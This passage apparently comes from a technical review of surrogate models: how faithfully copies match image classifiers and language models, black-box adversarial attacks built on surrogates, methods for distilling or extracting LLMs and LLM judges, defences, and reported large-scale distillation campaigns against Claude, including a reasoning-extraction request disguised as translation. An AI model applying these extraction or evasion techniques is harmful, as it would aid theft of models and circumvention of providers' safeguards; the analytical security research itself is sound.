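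The R² score avoids this problem because it compares the surrogate's error with the variation in the target's output. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used it to test surrogates trained on pairs of points that bracket the boundary, much as DualCF does with counterfactuals. The method adds noise to x, pushes each noisy copy across the target's boundary, pushes the result back, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs. Only one of its four versions works on a black box, because the others need the target's gradients. That version averaged an R² of 0.831 over 18 targets, compared with 0.502 for LIME.

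Part of that gap comes from the test, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and LIME's is much wider. The averages also combine very different results. On a neural network that classifies forest cover, the black-box version scored 0.863 and LIME 0.026, but on one income classifier LIME scored higher, with 0.946 to the black-box version's 0.744.

In the same experiments, the number of noisy copies mattered more than the radius of the region. With 150 copies, reducing the radius from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the average R² of the four versions from 0.890 to 0.908. With the radius fixed at 0.2, increasing the number of copies from 50 to 150 raised the average from 0.840 to 0.908.

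### How far agreement extends from a queried point

A query gives the target's answer at one point. Whether the surrogate and the target also agree near that point depends on their margins and on how quickly their outputs change.

Let m be a model's margin at the queried point, and suppose that none of its class probabilities changes by more than L per unit of distance. L is the model's slope. Distance here means the largest change to any one feature, so the points within distance r form a box with half-width r. Moving a distance r lowers the top probability by at most Lr and raises a rival's by at most Lr. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2Lr, and the model's answer can't change while

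r < m / (2L)

If the target T and the surrogate S give the same answer at the queried point, they agree at every distance below the smaller of m_T / (2L_T) and m_S / (2L_S), where m is each model's margin and L is its slope. Suppose both have a slope of 10, the target's margin is 0.6 and the surrogate's is 0.2. The target's answer is guaranteed not to change below a distance of 0.03, and the surrogate's below 0.01, so the two are guaranteed to agree only below 0.01. For a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a change of about two and a half brightness levels out of 255.

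The argument holds only if both models have a margin and a bounded slope. If only the surrogate does, the target's prediction could still change very close to the queried point. Whoever trained the surrogate can calculate a limit on its slope from its weights, and a soft label gives the target's margin at the queried point. But queries alone can't determine the target's steepest slope, because its output could jump anywhere between the queried points.

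Each model gives a single answer throughout the guaranteed box, so the guarantee provides no information about the shape of the decision boundary. The margin shrinks towards zero as the input gets closer to the boundary, and the box shrinks with it.

A second version of the argument uses the difference between the models. If their probabilities differ by at most e at the queried point, and the difference changes by at most β per unit of distance, then they differ by at most e + βr at distance r from that point. They give the same answer wherever the target's margin is more than 2(e + βr). A surrogate that matches the target's slope as well as its value has a small β, so this version can extend the guarantee much further, including to points close to the boundary. An outsider can't measure β with queries either, because it depends on the target's slope.

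### Covering a region with queries

To guarantee agreement throughout a larger region, someone could query enough points for the boxes around them to cover it. If each box is half as wide as the region, the number needed doubles with each added feature, from 4 for two features to 1,024 for ten.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features. Covering a box with boxes of half its radius therefore takes 2³⁰⁷² of them, a number with 925 digits. No arrangement uses fewer, because the large box has 2³⁰⁷² corners and a narrower box can't contain two of them. For the same reason, a region only 1% wider than a single guaranteed box needs 2³⁰⁷² queries. The number of boxes of radius 0.01 needed to cover a region of radius 0.125 is more than 12.5³⁰⁷², which has 3,370 digits.

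A small region is therefore easier to match only because the target is likely to be simpler there. The region still has 3,072 dimensions, and the count applies when nothing is known about the target except its slope.

Knowing the target's form can make an exact local copy possible. A ReLU network, for example, is linear within each of many regions, apart from the final softmax. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to recover the linear rule around an input by querying a small set of nearby points and solving the resulting linear equations. There are more equations than unknowns, so they normally have a solution only if all the points lie in the same linear region. For one score and 3,072 features there are 3,073 unknowns, so a few thousand queries are enough, whereas covering the neighbourhood with queries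 would be infeasible. The recovered rule holds only within that linear region, and the method needs the target's probabilities.

When the target's form is unknown, the algorithm in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) can still search for the largest box around an input in which a local surrogate stays faithful. It compares the two models at sampled points in a box, then tries a larger box if the surrogate is faithful at every point and a smaller one if it isn't. Since a finite number of queries can't check every point, the result holds only with high probability.

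A fault is a part of the box where the surrogate is unfaithful. With 1,000 random queries, the algorithm almost never misses a fault that covers 1% of the box, but it misses a fault that covers 0.01% about 90% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues' most elaborate strategy concentrates its queries around the points where fidelity is lowest. This helps if fidelity declines gradually towards the fault, but much less if the fault is an isolated spot.

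### Model Mimic Attack

Adversarial examples can occupy a tiny part of a neighbourhood, so random queries are a poor way to find them. Lukyanov and colleagues use a local surrogate instead. Their 2024 method, Model Mimic Attack, works in rounds:

1. **Query a few images.** The starting transfer set contains the photograph under attack and some random images, with the target's soft labels.
2. **Train the surrogate** until it closely matches the target on the transfer set.
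3. **Attack the surrogate.** Use its gradients to find small changes to the photograph that alter its answer.
4. **Query the results.** If the target's answer changes to the same class as the surrogate's, the attack has succeeded. Whatever the target answers, the altered images join the transfer set for the next round.

Every failed example is a point near the photograph where the models disagree, so retraining corrects the surrogate where its mistakes affect the attack. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.05. The main target was the 50-layer network ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 to only 82% accuracy. The table shows the average number of queries the attack needed with each surrogate to find the first adversarial example.

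| Surrogate | Starting images | Altered images per round | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 600 | 400 | 4,160 |
| ResNet-18 | 600 | 200 | 530 |
| Small convolutional network | 10 | 10 | 32.8 |
| Small convolutional network | 5 | 5 | None found |

Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that simpler surrogates need fewer queries. But size wasn't the only difference between the surrogates, because the larger networks also had larger starting sets and used more images per round. At 400 images a round, 4,160 queries take about ten rounds, while 33 queries at ten a round take about three. The figures for the larger networks also seem to leave out the starting images, since the ResNet-18 surrogate started with 600 images but reportedly needed only 530 queries.

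The small network succeeded after seeing far too few images to learn CIFAR-10. This suggests that an attack can work with a surrogate that isn't faithful in general, although five starting images were too few for the attack to work.

More training near the photograph hardly improved the surrogate for this purpose. After ten queries in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 66% of the examples that fooled the surrogate also changed the target's answer. After 170 queries the share was 68%, so the two models still disagreed on about a third of these examples. The share was slightly higher in the last two rounds, but those figures rest on few examples. On CIFAR-100 it stayed close to 85% for most of the run. The surrogate's fidelity may still have improved at ordinary nearby points, because the attack searches in each round for new places where the latest surrogate's answer changes. Testing random changes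 of the same size would show how much of the 66% was due to the surrogate.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that their method succeeds after a finite number of rounds if the surrogate closely matches the target's soft labels on the whole transfer set, the difference between the models has a bounded slope, and every surrogate has an adversarial example within the permitted distance. The proof uses the second version of the margin argument. An infinite sequence of points in a bounded region must include two that are very close together. The surrogate has trained on the earlier point, so it must nearly match the target at the later one.

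The number of rounds, though finite, could still be enormous. The proof allows each new point to stay some distance from all the earlier ones until the region is full, and the number of points that fit grows with the dimension in the same way as the covering count. The theorem also covers only soft labels and requires the surrogate to have a sufficient margin at the final adversarial example. An attack that stops just across the boundary may not provide that margin.

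### Contract and Conquer

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, March 2026) replaces this open-ended guarantee with a definite number of rounds by shrinking the region that the attack searches. The method works with hard or soft labels.

Their transfer set starts with the photograph under attack and the 299 images closest to it from a random pool of 10,000. A ResNet-18 surrogate trains on the target's outputs for 100 epochs. An attack on the surrogate then searches a box of radius 0.125 around the photograph. If the adversarial example doesn't transfer to the target, it joins the transfer set with the target's output, and the surrogate trains again. The next search covers only the part of the original box near the failed example, within a radius of 0.99 times the distance between the last two examples.

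The 299 nearest images probably all lie outside the attack's box, leaving the photograph itself as the only starting point inside it, because two different photographs almost always differ by more than 0.125 in at least one pixel. All the surrogate's other information about the box comes from failed adversarial examples.

Chistyakova and Pautov attacked 100 photographs in each experiment, usually with a budget of 500 queries. Their method found an adversarial example for every photograph in all eight combinations of target, dataset and label type. The table shows the average largest pixel change with hard labels. ViT-B is a transformer. GeoDA and HopSkipJump query the target without training a surrogate.

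| Target and images | Contract and Conquer | GeoDA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.153 | 0.180 | 0.361 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.563 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.292 |

The surrogate had a clear advantage over HopSkipJump but only a small one over GeoDA, which nearly disappeared in the last row. However, GeoDA failed on 4% and 6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of the stated settings can't apply to every row. The two ImageNet averages are larger than the search radius of 0.125, and the ResNet-50 runs on CIFAR-10 had a budget of only 300 queries, which a starting set of 300 would have used up.

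### How the 2026 guarantee works

The lemma behind Contract and Conquer uses only the surrogate's margin and slope. It assumes that the surrogate gives the target's answer at every point in the transfer set with a margin above 2ε, that its slope never exceeds γ, and that the attack on the surrogate finds an adversarial example in every round. Call the example from round j zⱼ, the starting radius δ and the contraction factor t. The proof then runs as follows:

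1. Each example lies within a shrinking distance of the one before. In round j that distance is at most t^(j−1) · δ.
2. The surrogate in round j has trained on the previous example, so it gives the target's answer there with a margin above 2ε.
3. Once the distance is below ε/γ, the surrogate's answer can't change between the two examples. Its answer at zⱼ is therefore the target's answer at zⱼ₋₁.
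4. Since zⱼ fools the surrogate, that answer is wrong. The target must already have given a wrong answer at zⱼ₋₁, so zⱼ₋₁ was an adversarial example for the target.

The lemma depends most on its third assumption, that every round produces an adversarial example. Suppose the target gives the correct answer everywhere in the original box. Every failed example then joins the transfer set with the correct label. Once the search region is small enough, the surrogate's margin and slope force it to give the correct answer throughout, so the attack on it finds no adversarial example and the assumption fails. The lemma therefore can't guarantee an adversarial example for a target that has none nearby, and nobody can know in advance whether the assumption will hold for a particular photograph. Chistyakova and Pautov say that users can check it in practice, and they list weakening it as future work.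 Users can check it only one round at a time.

The number of rounds also matters. The distance has to fall to ε/γ, which requires

t^(j−1) · δ ≤ ε/γ

With their radius of 0.125 and contraction factor of 0.99, suppose that ε is 0.1, which means a margin of 0.2, and that the slope is 10. The distance then has to fall from 0.125 to 0.01, and

ln(0.01 / 0.125) / ln(0.99) ≈ 251.3

so the guarantee takes 252 rounds. A budget of 500 leaves only 200 queries after the starting set. At one query per round, the radius limit in the 200th round is still 0.017. In practice the method sends ten examples per round for speed, which leaves about 20 rounds, and the limit falls only to 0.103. With these values, the lemma can't explain why the attack succeeded every time. A steeper surrogate would make the shortfall worse, since a slope of 100 would take 481 rounds.

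Faster contraction would fit the budget. With a factor of 0.9 the same guarantee takes 24 rounds, and with 0.5 it takes four. But the search would then quickly narrow to wherever the first few examples happened to lie, and the surrogate would be more likely to run out of adversarial examples there.

The guarantee needs hundreds of rounds instead of 2³⁰⁷² queries because the method follows a single chain of shrinking regions rather than covering the whole box. A successful attack therefore shows only that the surrogate and the target agree on the original photograph and the altered one. They could disagree almost everywhere else in the box.

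Chistyakova and Pautov report success rates, query counts and distances, but not fidelity within the box. Measuring fidelity would take a separate test on fresh points, as Dhurandhar and colleagues do for explanations. If the surrogate matched the target on 300 random points from the final search region, we could say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate there is at most about 1%. That test would need more queries than the attack has left after its starting set, and it could still miss a small pocket of adversarial examples.

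## Surrogates of language models

A language model answers in text, one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so it works like a classifier that runs hundreds of times per answer. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

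A service that returns only text shows which token the target picked at each step, but not the probabilities that make up the soft label. A 500-token answer to one query therefore gives the copier 500 hard labels, each for a text one token longer than the last.

### One answer out of many

The copier trains the surrogate to assign high probability to the target's answers. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x is −log q(y | x), where q is the surrogate's probability. Averaged over many samples from the target, this loss approaches the cross-entropy in the distillation loss at temperature 1, which is smallest when the two models' probabilities match. A surrogate could therefore learn the target's probabilities from text alone, but it might need a great many samples.

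Suppose someone asks a target whether a film is worth seeing, and it answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A single query probably returns "yes", and a surrogate that fits this answer perfectly will always say "yes". The chance of seeing both answers is 63% with three samples and 83% with five. Estimating the 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 samples. If the copier sets the sampling temperature to zero, the target always picks its most likely token, so "no" never appears, however many queries the copier sends.

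Sampling only one answer per prompt does less harm when many prompts are alike. If the target has a 70% chance of answering "yes" to each of a thousand similar questions, about 700 of its answers will be "yes", and a surrogate that doesn't memorise individual prompts will learn roughly the right probability.

### Errors that compound

The surrogate is trained to predict each token from the target's preceding tokens, but in use it continues from its own. If at each step it has a 1% chance of picking a token the target would never have picked, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no such token, and a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance. Many of these tokens are harmless, but after each one the surrogate is continuing a text unlike those in its transfer set, which makes another more likely.

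On-policy distillation deals with this by training the surrogate on its own text. The surrogate generates an answer, the target gives its probabilities for every token of that answer, and training brings the surrogate's probabilities closer to the target's. This method needs the target's probabilities, so a copier who receives only text can't use it.

Even with full access, the target helps less as answers get longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a surrogate with 1.5 billion parameters begin solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and a target with 32 billion finish them. As the surrogate's openings got longer, the target reached the right answer less often and was less confident about the next token. It stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. A target that spreads its probability evenly over many tokens gives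 the surrogate little information about which one to choose. Raising the maximum answer length in training from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved the surrogate, but at 39,000 tokens it got worse.

One method rewards the surrogate for producing tokens that leave the target model confident about what comes next. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter surrogate on six mathematics and coding benchmarks by 2.57 points.

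### Fine-tuning, with and without a proxy

The standard black-box method, called sequence-level knowledge distillation, is to fine-tune the surrogate on the target's answers. *SODA* (2026) describes it as simple, stable and the usual baseline. The method does not address compounding errors and uses only the tokens that the target generated.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to fill in the missing probabilities with a proxy, a large open model that first learns to imitate the target. Their target was GPT-4, the proxy was Llama-2-70B and the surrogate was Llama-2-7B. They collected a million GPT-4 answers and proceeded as follows:

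1. **Warm up the proxy** by fine-tuning it on 10% of the answers.
2. **Align the proxy with the target** on another 45%. The proxy keeps fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers and also writes its own, and a preference loss trains it to favour GPT-4's answer over its own.
3. **Train the surrogate** on the remaining 45%, using GPT-4's text as hard labels and the proxy's token probabilities as soft labels.

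The proxy's soft labels get more weight on answers to which the proxy assigns a higher probability. The weight is 0.5 for an answer of average log-probability, 0.73 for one a standard deviation above average and 0.27 for one a standard deviation below. The table gives the surrogate's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| What the surrogate learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
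| GPT-4's answers | 53.66 |
| GPT-4's answers and a proxy that never learned to imitate GPT-4 | 52.82 |
| The aligned proxy alone | 53.84 |
| GPT-4's answers and the aligned proxy | 56.78 |

The proxy helped only after alignment, so adding soft labels alone doesn't explain the gain. But these scores measure accuracy, and the soft labels describe the proxy, whose probabilities still differed from the target's after alignment, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Vo and colleagues' preliminary surrogate for image classifiers has the same weakness.

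*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later included the proxy method in a comparison of ways to copy language models that grade other models' answers. The method's surrogates gave the target's exact grade more often than plainly fine-tuned ones in 8 of 16 settings. When the task was to pick the better of two answers, they matched the target more often in only 2 of 16. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one well, but their results do not suggest that a proxy reliably improves fidelity.

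### Scoring the surrogate's own answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026) applies on-policy training to targets that return only text. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), adds a discriminator, a model that scores answers. After ordinary fine-tuning as a warm-up, the surrogate answers prompts that the target has already answered. The discriminator learns to score the target's answers higher than the surrogate's, and reinforcement learning trains the surrogate to raise its own score. As the surrogate improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences.

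GAD trains the surrogate on text it wrote itself, which addresses compounding errors without the target's probabilities. With GPT-5-Chat as the target, a surrogate based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became comparable to it on an automatic test of chat answers graded by GPT-4o. This test measures quality, and two models can write equally good answers that differ in content. Training a new discriminator and measuring how often it could tell the two models apart would test fidelity more directly.

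*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the discriminator's score also depends on which of the surrogate's answers it has seen. If the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it may stop penalising a mistake that the surrogate no longer makes, and the mistake could return. The paper's method keeps comparisons with older answers in the training data to stabilise the score. SODA drops the discriminator and instead pairs each of the target's answers with one from the surrogate, then trains the surrogate to prefer the target's.

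### Measuring fidelity in text

Top-1 agreement still works for questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a letter. For longer text, researchers mostly use similarity scores. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore matches words by meaning, using a language model's internal representation of each word. After the usual rescaling, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Another approach turns each whole answer into a vector and compares the vectors' directions.

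As with CAPA, a perfect copy can score low on these measures when the target samples its answers. In the film example, a perfect copy would match the target only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a surrogate that always said "yes" would match it 70% of the time. Scoring one answer per prompt can therefore rank a surrogate that has lost the target's variety above a perfect copy.

### Agreement and task performance

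*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* distilled models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families into smaller members of the same family. The researchers measured top-1 agreement on final answers and used BLEU to compare the surrogates' written reasoning with the targets'. They calculated rank correlations between these measures and the surrogates' performance. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed.

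| Mathematics test | Correlation with agreement | Correlation with reasoning similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| AddSub | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| MultiArith | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| SVAMP | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| SingleEq | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Only the agreement correlations for MultiArith and SVAMP were statistically significant, and both were negative. The researchers suggest that good surrogates depart from the target instead of mimicking it. That would be surprising on an easy test, because two accurate models must agree on most questions.

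The explanation may be that "performance" here means improvement from distillation. The text accompanying a neighbouring table describes it that way, and the table shows it falling as surrogates get larger. If the agreement table uses the same measure, it relates agreement to how much a surrogate improved, not to how accurate it became. Small surrogates improved most, so model size alone could produce a correlation. Two of the three distillation methods also used the target's probabilities, which a text-only service wouldn't provide.

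The surrogates depended on the target's outputs. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the target's logits, one surrogate's score on the mathematics tests fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. Even so, a surrogate could become more accurate without reproducing the target's reasoning. Image classifiers show a similar tension between accuracy and fidelity.

### Whether the surrogate keeps the target's variety

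In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) tested whether training a surrogate on one answer per prompt narrows its range of answers, as in the film example. They distilled GPT-2 into DistilGPT2, both small, old models, on biomedical questions. The surrogates' answers varied noticeably less than the target's.

They also tried training on several answers per prompt. In the table, R² measures how well the variation in the target's answers to a question predicts the variation in the surrogate's. Variance weighting, their own method, combines the two models' answers and gives more weight to the model whose answers vary less.

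| Training data | Similarity to the correct answer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One target answer per prompt | 0.319 | 0.071 |
| Three | 0.346 | 0.109 |
| Five | 0.353 | 0.138 |
| Five, with variance weighting | 0.365 | 0.152 |
| Direct fine-tuning, without distillation | not given | 0.151 |

Distilling from more answers improved both measures. But a model fine-tuned without distillation already had an R² of 0.151. Distilling from one answer halved that, and distilling from five answers with the best method only restored it.

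In another experiment, Cui and Pei trained 20 surrogates from the same starting weights on the same answers from the target. The surrogates' answers varied slightly more than the target's, though Cui and Pei call the difference negligible. Training on one answer per prompt therefore doesn't always make a surrogate's answers less varied, perhaps because a lightly fine-tuned model keeps much of the variety it had before. Small random changes to the starting weights made the surrogates less like the target and less like one another.

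### Copying a judge

Grading is a convenient task for measuring fidelity because the outputs are short. Sun and colleagues copied four large models that rate answers to users' requests. Their method, JudgeStealer, collects only scores from 1 to 10 from the target and derives comparisons and rankings from them. It sends answers that differ from earlier ones, that the surrogate scores with low confidence, or that reveal a bias in the surrogate, such as one toward longer text.

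What they call accuracy is agreement with the target. The table gives it for Qwen3-1.7B surrogates on prompts from GPT4All, a public collection.

| Target | Exact score, plain fine-tuning | Exact score, JudgeStealer | Within one point | Better of two answers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.8% | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
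| Qwen3-235B | 30.0% | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

The paper's headline figure for scoring, 73.3%, is the share of surrogate scores within one point of the target's. Two judges picking scores at random would be that close 28% of the time. The best exact-match rate was 54.0%, and for GPT-5.4 the surrogate gave a different score on almost two thirds of answers.

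The surrogates matched the targets much more closely on comparisons. On average, a target's own scores predicted its direct choice between two answers 88.7% of the time, so a surrogate that learned comparisons from scores probably couldn't do much better than that. The surrogates reached 78% to 87%. Some of this agreement must come from pairs in which one answer is plainly better, since any competent judge would choose it. Larger surrogates generally matched the target better, although the gains on comparisons shrank above 4 billion parameters.

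### Six methods on the same models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six methods with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the surrogate. Each method used up to 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, and BERTScore compares the two models' answers to 3,000 new prompts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

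| Method | Accuracy | BERTScore | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS, which generates follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| Model Leeching, which keeps only the extracted answer | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD, which compares pairs of the surrogate's own answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

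GAD did badly on this benchmark, with more than half of the four-word sequences in its output repeated. This conflicts with the result for GPT-5-Chat, but the benchmark used only 1,000 prompts and didn't tune the shared adapter settings for each method. Adversarial training may need more data or more careful tuning.

More queries didn't help either. The table gives BERTScore at three query budgets.

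| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |

With 100 queries, plain fine-tuning updates the surrogate's weights only three or four times. The surrogate can hardly have learned anything from so few updates, so its score of 0.343 must be close to what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would get without distillation. The surrogate and its target come from the same developer and probably wrote alike before distillation. On this measure, none of the methods clearly made the surrogate more faithful, and several made it less so. Repetition under plain fine-tuning rose to 0.464 at 10,000 queries, which suggests a fault in training rather than a lack of information in the target's answers.

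Another way to measure fidelity is to test whether a defender can recognise a copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave 508 multiple-choice questions to the target model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and to three surrogates and four other models.

| Model | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the surrogates' starting point | 27.8% |
| Surrogate, plain fine-tuning | 25.2% |
| Surrogate, SODA | 25.4% |
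| Surrogate, QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

Plain fine-tuning on 1,000 answers did not bring the surrogate closer to the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers hadn't trained on the target's answers, agreed with the target far more than any surrogate did, so a defender who took high agreement as proof of copying would have accused the wrong model. Its agreement may have been higher because it is better at multiple-choice questions and comes from the same developer as the target.

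How well other defences worked depended on the attack. Two detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, whose generated follow-up questions form an unusual pattern. They flagged at most 5% of the batches for plain fine-tuning, which used ordinary prompts. Antidistillation sampling, which alters the target's text to make it less useful for training, lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and its BERTScore from 0.142 to −0.074, but barely affected SODA.

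### Style and ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) argued that imitation copies a model's manner more than its abilities. Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and persona and followed instructions better, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these shortfalls. The paper concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models rather than imitation.

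Some later results support this. After fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, Llama-2-7B scored 49.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It scored 53.1% with the proxy, and GPT-4 scored 92%. The gap remained after training on several hundred thousand answers, even though the training data included examples that GPT-4 had generated from the benchmarks' training sets.

Text can also transfer ability. In the 2025 Qwen and Llama experiments, distillation from text alone beat ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and commonsense reasoning but not on instruction following, almost the reverse of the 2023 pattern. The surrogates trained on the same kinds of problems as those in the tests, so the results are evidence of gains on chosen skills, not of a broad copy of the target's abilities.

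Neither Model Leeching nor GAD settles the dispute. Model Leeching's surrogate seemed to show ability without style, since it kept an accuracy of 61% while its answers stopped resembling the target's. But it was already about that accurate after 100 queries, so it probably had the ability before it was trained on the target's answers. GAD's success against GPT-5-Chat rests on chat ratings, the kind of evaluation that misled people in 2023, and an automatic grader may also reward style.

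The 2023 claim that imitation transfers only style is therefore too strong, but a surrogate's own pretraining still limits what it can learn from text.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

AI companies evidently think that training on a model's text transfers valuable abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

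Anthropic's later figures are much larger. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), the company's September report describes almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributes 151 million of them, between May and July, to Alibaba. The copiers mainly sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. One tried to extract it by disguising the request as a translation task.

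The American agencies' advisory of the same month adds StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that DeepSeek used such data to train its R1 and V3 models. According to the agencies, copiers spread requests over several providers, switch routes automatically when a company blocks one, and check the answers for signs of a defence.

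Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut from 200 million exchanges would still leave 2 million, twice the number of answers Chen and colleagues used to distil GPT-4.

The number of exchanges copiers had with Claude doesn't show how closely any surrogate matches it. Measuring that would require giving both models the same new prompts and comparing their responses. Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, which would be at least one difference.

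## What disagreement costs when a surrogate is put to use

A surrogate that disagrees with its target on 10% of inputs may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, depending on which inputs those are and what people do with the answers.

### Finding adversarial examples

Security testers look for adversarial examples on a surrogate because they can see its gradients. The simplest standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel of an image x by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss:

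x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels. Each small change also raises the target's loss if the target's gradient has the same sign at that pixel, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the target's gradient has size a at each of d pixels, and the signs match at a share s of them. The target's loss then rises by about

(2s − 1) · d · ε · a

For a digit image with 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the loss rises by 3.9 if every sign matches. If only 60% match, it rises by 0.78, while random changes of the same size typically move it by 0.14 in either direction. A surrogate that predicts each pixel's sign only slightly better than chance can therefore be useful, because hundreds of small effects add up.

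In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, and that returned only hard labels. They trained a surrogate on the classifier's labels for 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and for altered versions of those digits, made using the surrogate's gradients. The surrogate was only 67% accurate, but 78.7% of its adversarial examples fooled the target when each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the target was about 95% accurate, the two models can't have agreed on more than about 72% of ordinary digits.

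The gradient signs of the two models matched more often than expected by chance, especially in the centre of the image, and surrogates with fewer matching signs had lower transfer. In Papernot and colleagues' comparison of nine surrogate architectures, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%. The correlation between the two was 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture. This suggests a strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and transfer, although Papernot and colleagues did not see one.

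### Which surrogates transfer well

In later experiments, some surrogates had high fidelity, but adversarial examples built on them transferred poorly to the target. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 30,000 hard-label queries and five surrogate architectures. Their attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Surrogate | Best agreement with the target | Transfer |
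|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.1% | 54.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.3% | 71.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| ResNet, the target's architecture | 75.3% | 97.6% |
| AlexNet | 64.3% | 59.7% |

The most faithful surrogate was among the worst for finding adversarial examples. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to differences in the decision boundaries. All five surrogates started from weights trained on ImageNet. If the target did too, that shared starting point could explain part of the ResNet's result.

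The choice of queries can have a similar effect even when the architecture stays the same. *PRADA* (2018) copied a traffic-sign classifier with about 110,000 queries and measured transfer, which is how often adversarial examples from the surrogate pushed the target into a chosen class. Queries made by randomly changing colours gave 62.5% agreement and 27.5% transfer. Queries that moved images towards other classes gave 47.6% agreement but 84.8% transfer, probably because the surrogate had learned how the target responds to the kind of input an attack produces.

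Higher fidelity still helps when it comes from a closer copy of the whole function. Jagielski and colleagues got 100% transfer of attacks from the networks whose weights they had recovered directly. For text classifiers, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) found that attacks through a distilled surrogate were up to slightly over twice as effective as other black-box attacks, and attributed this to the surrogate's fidelity.

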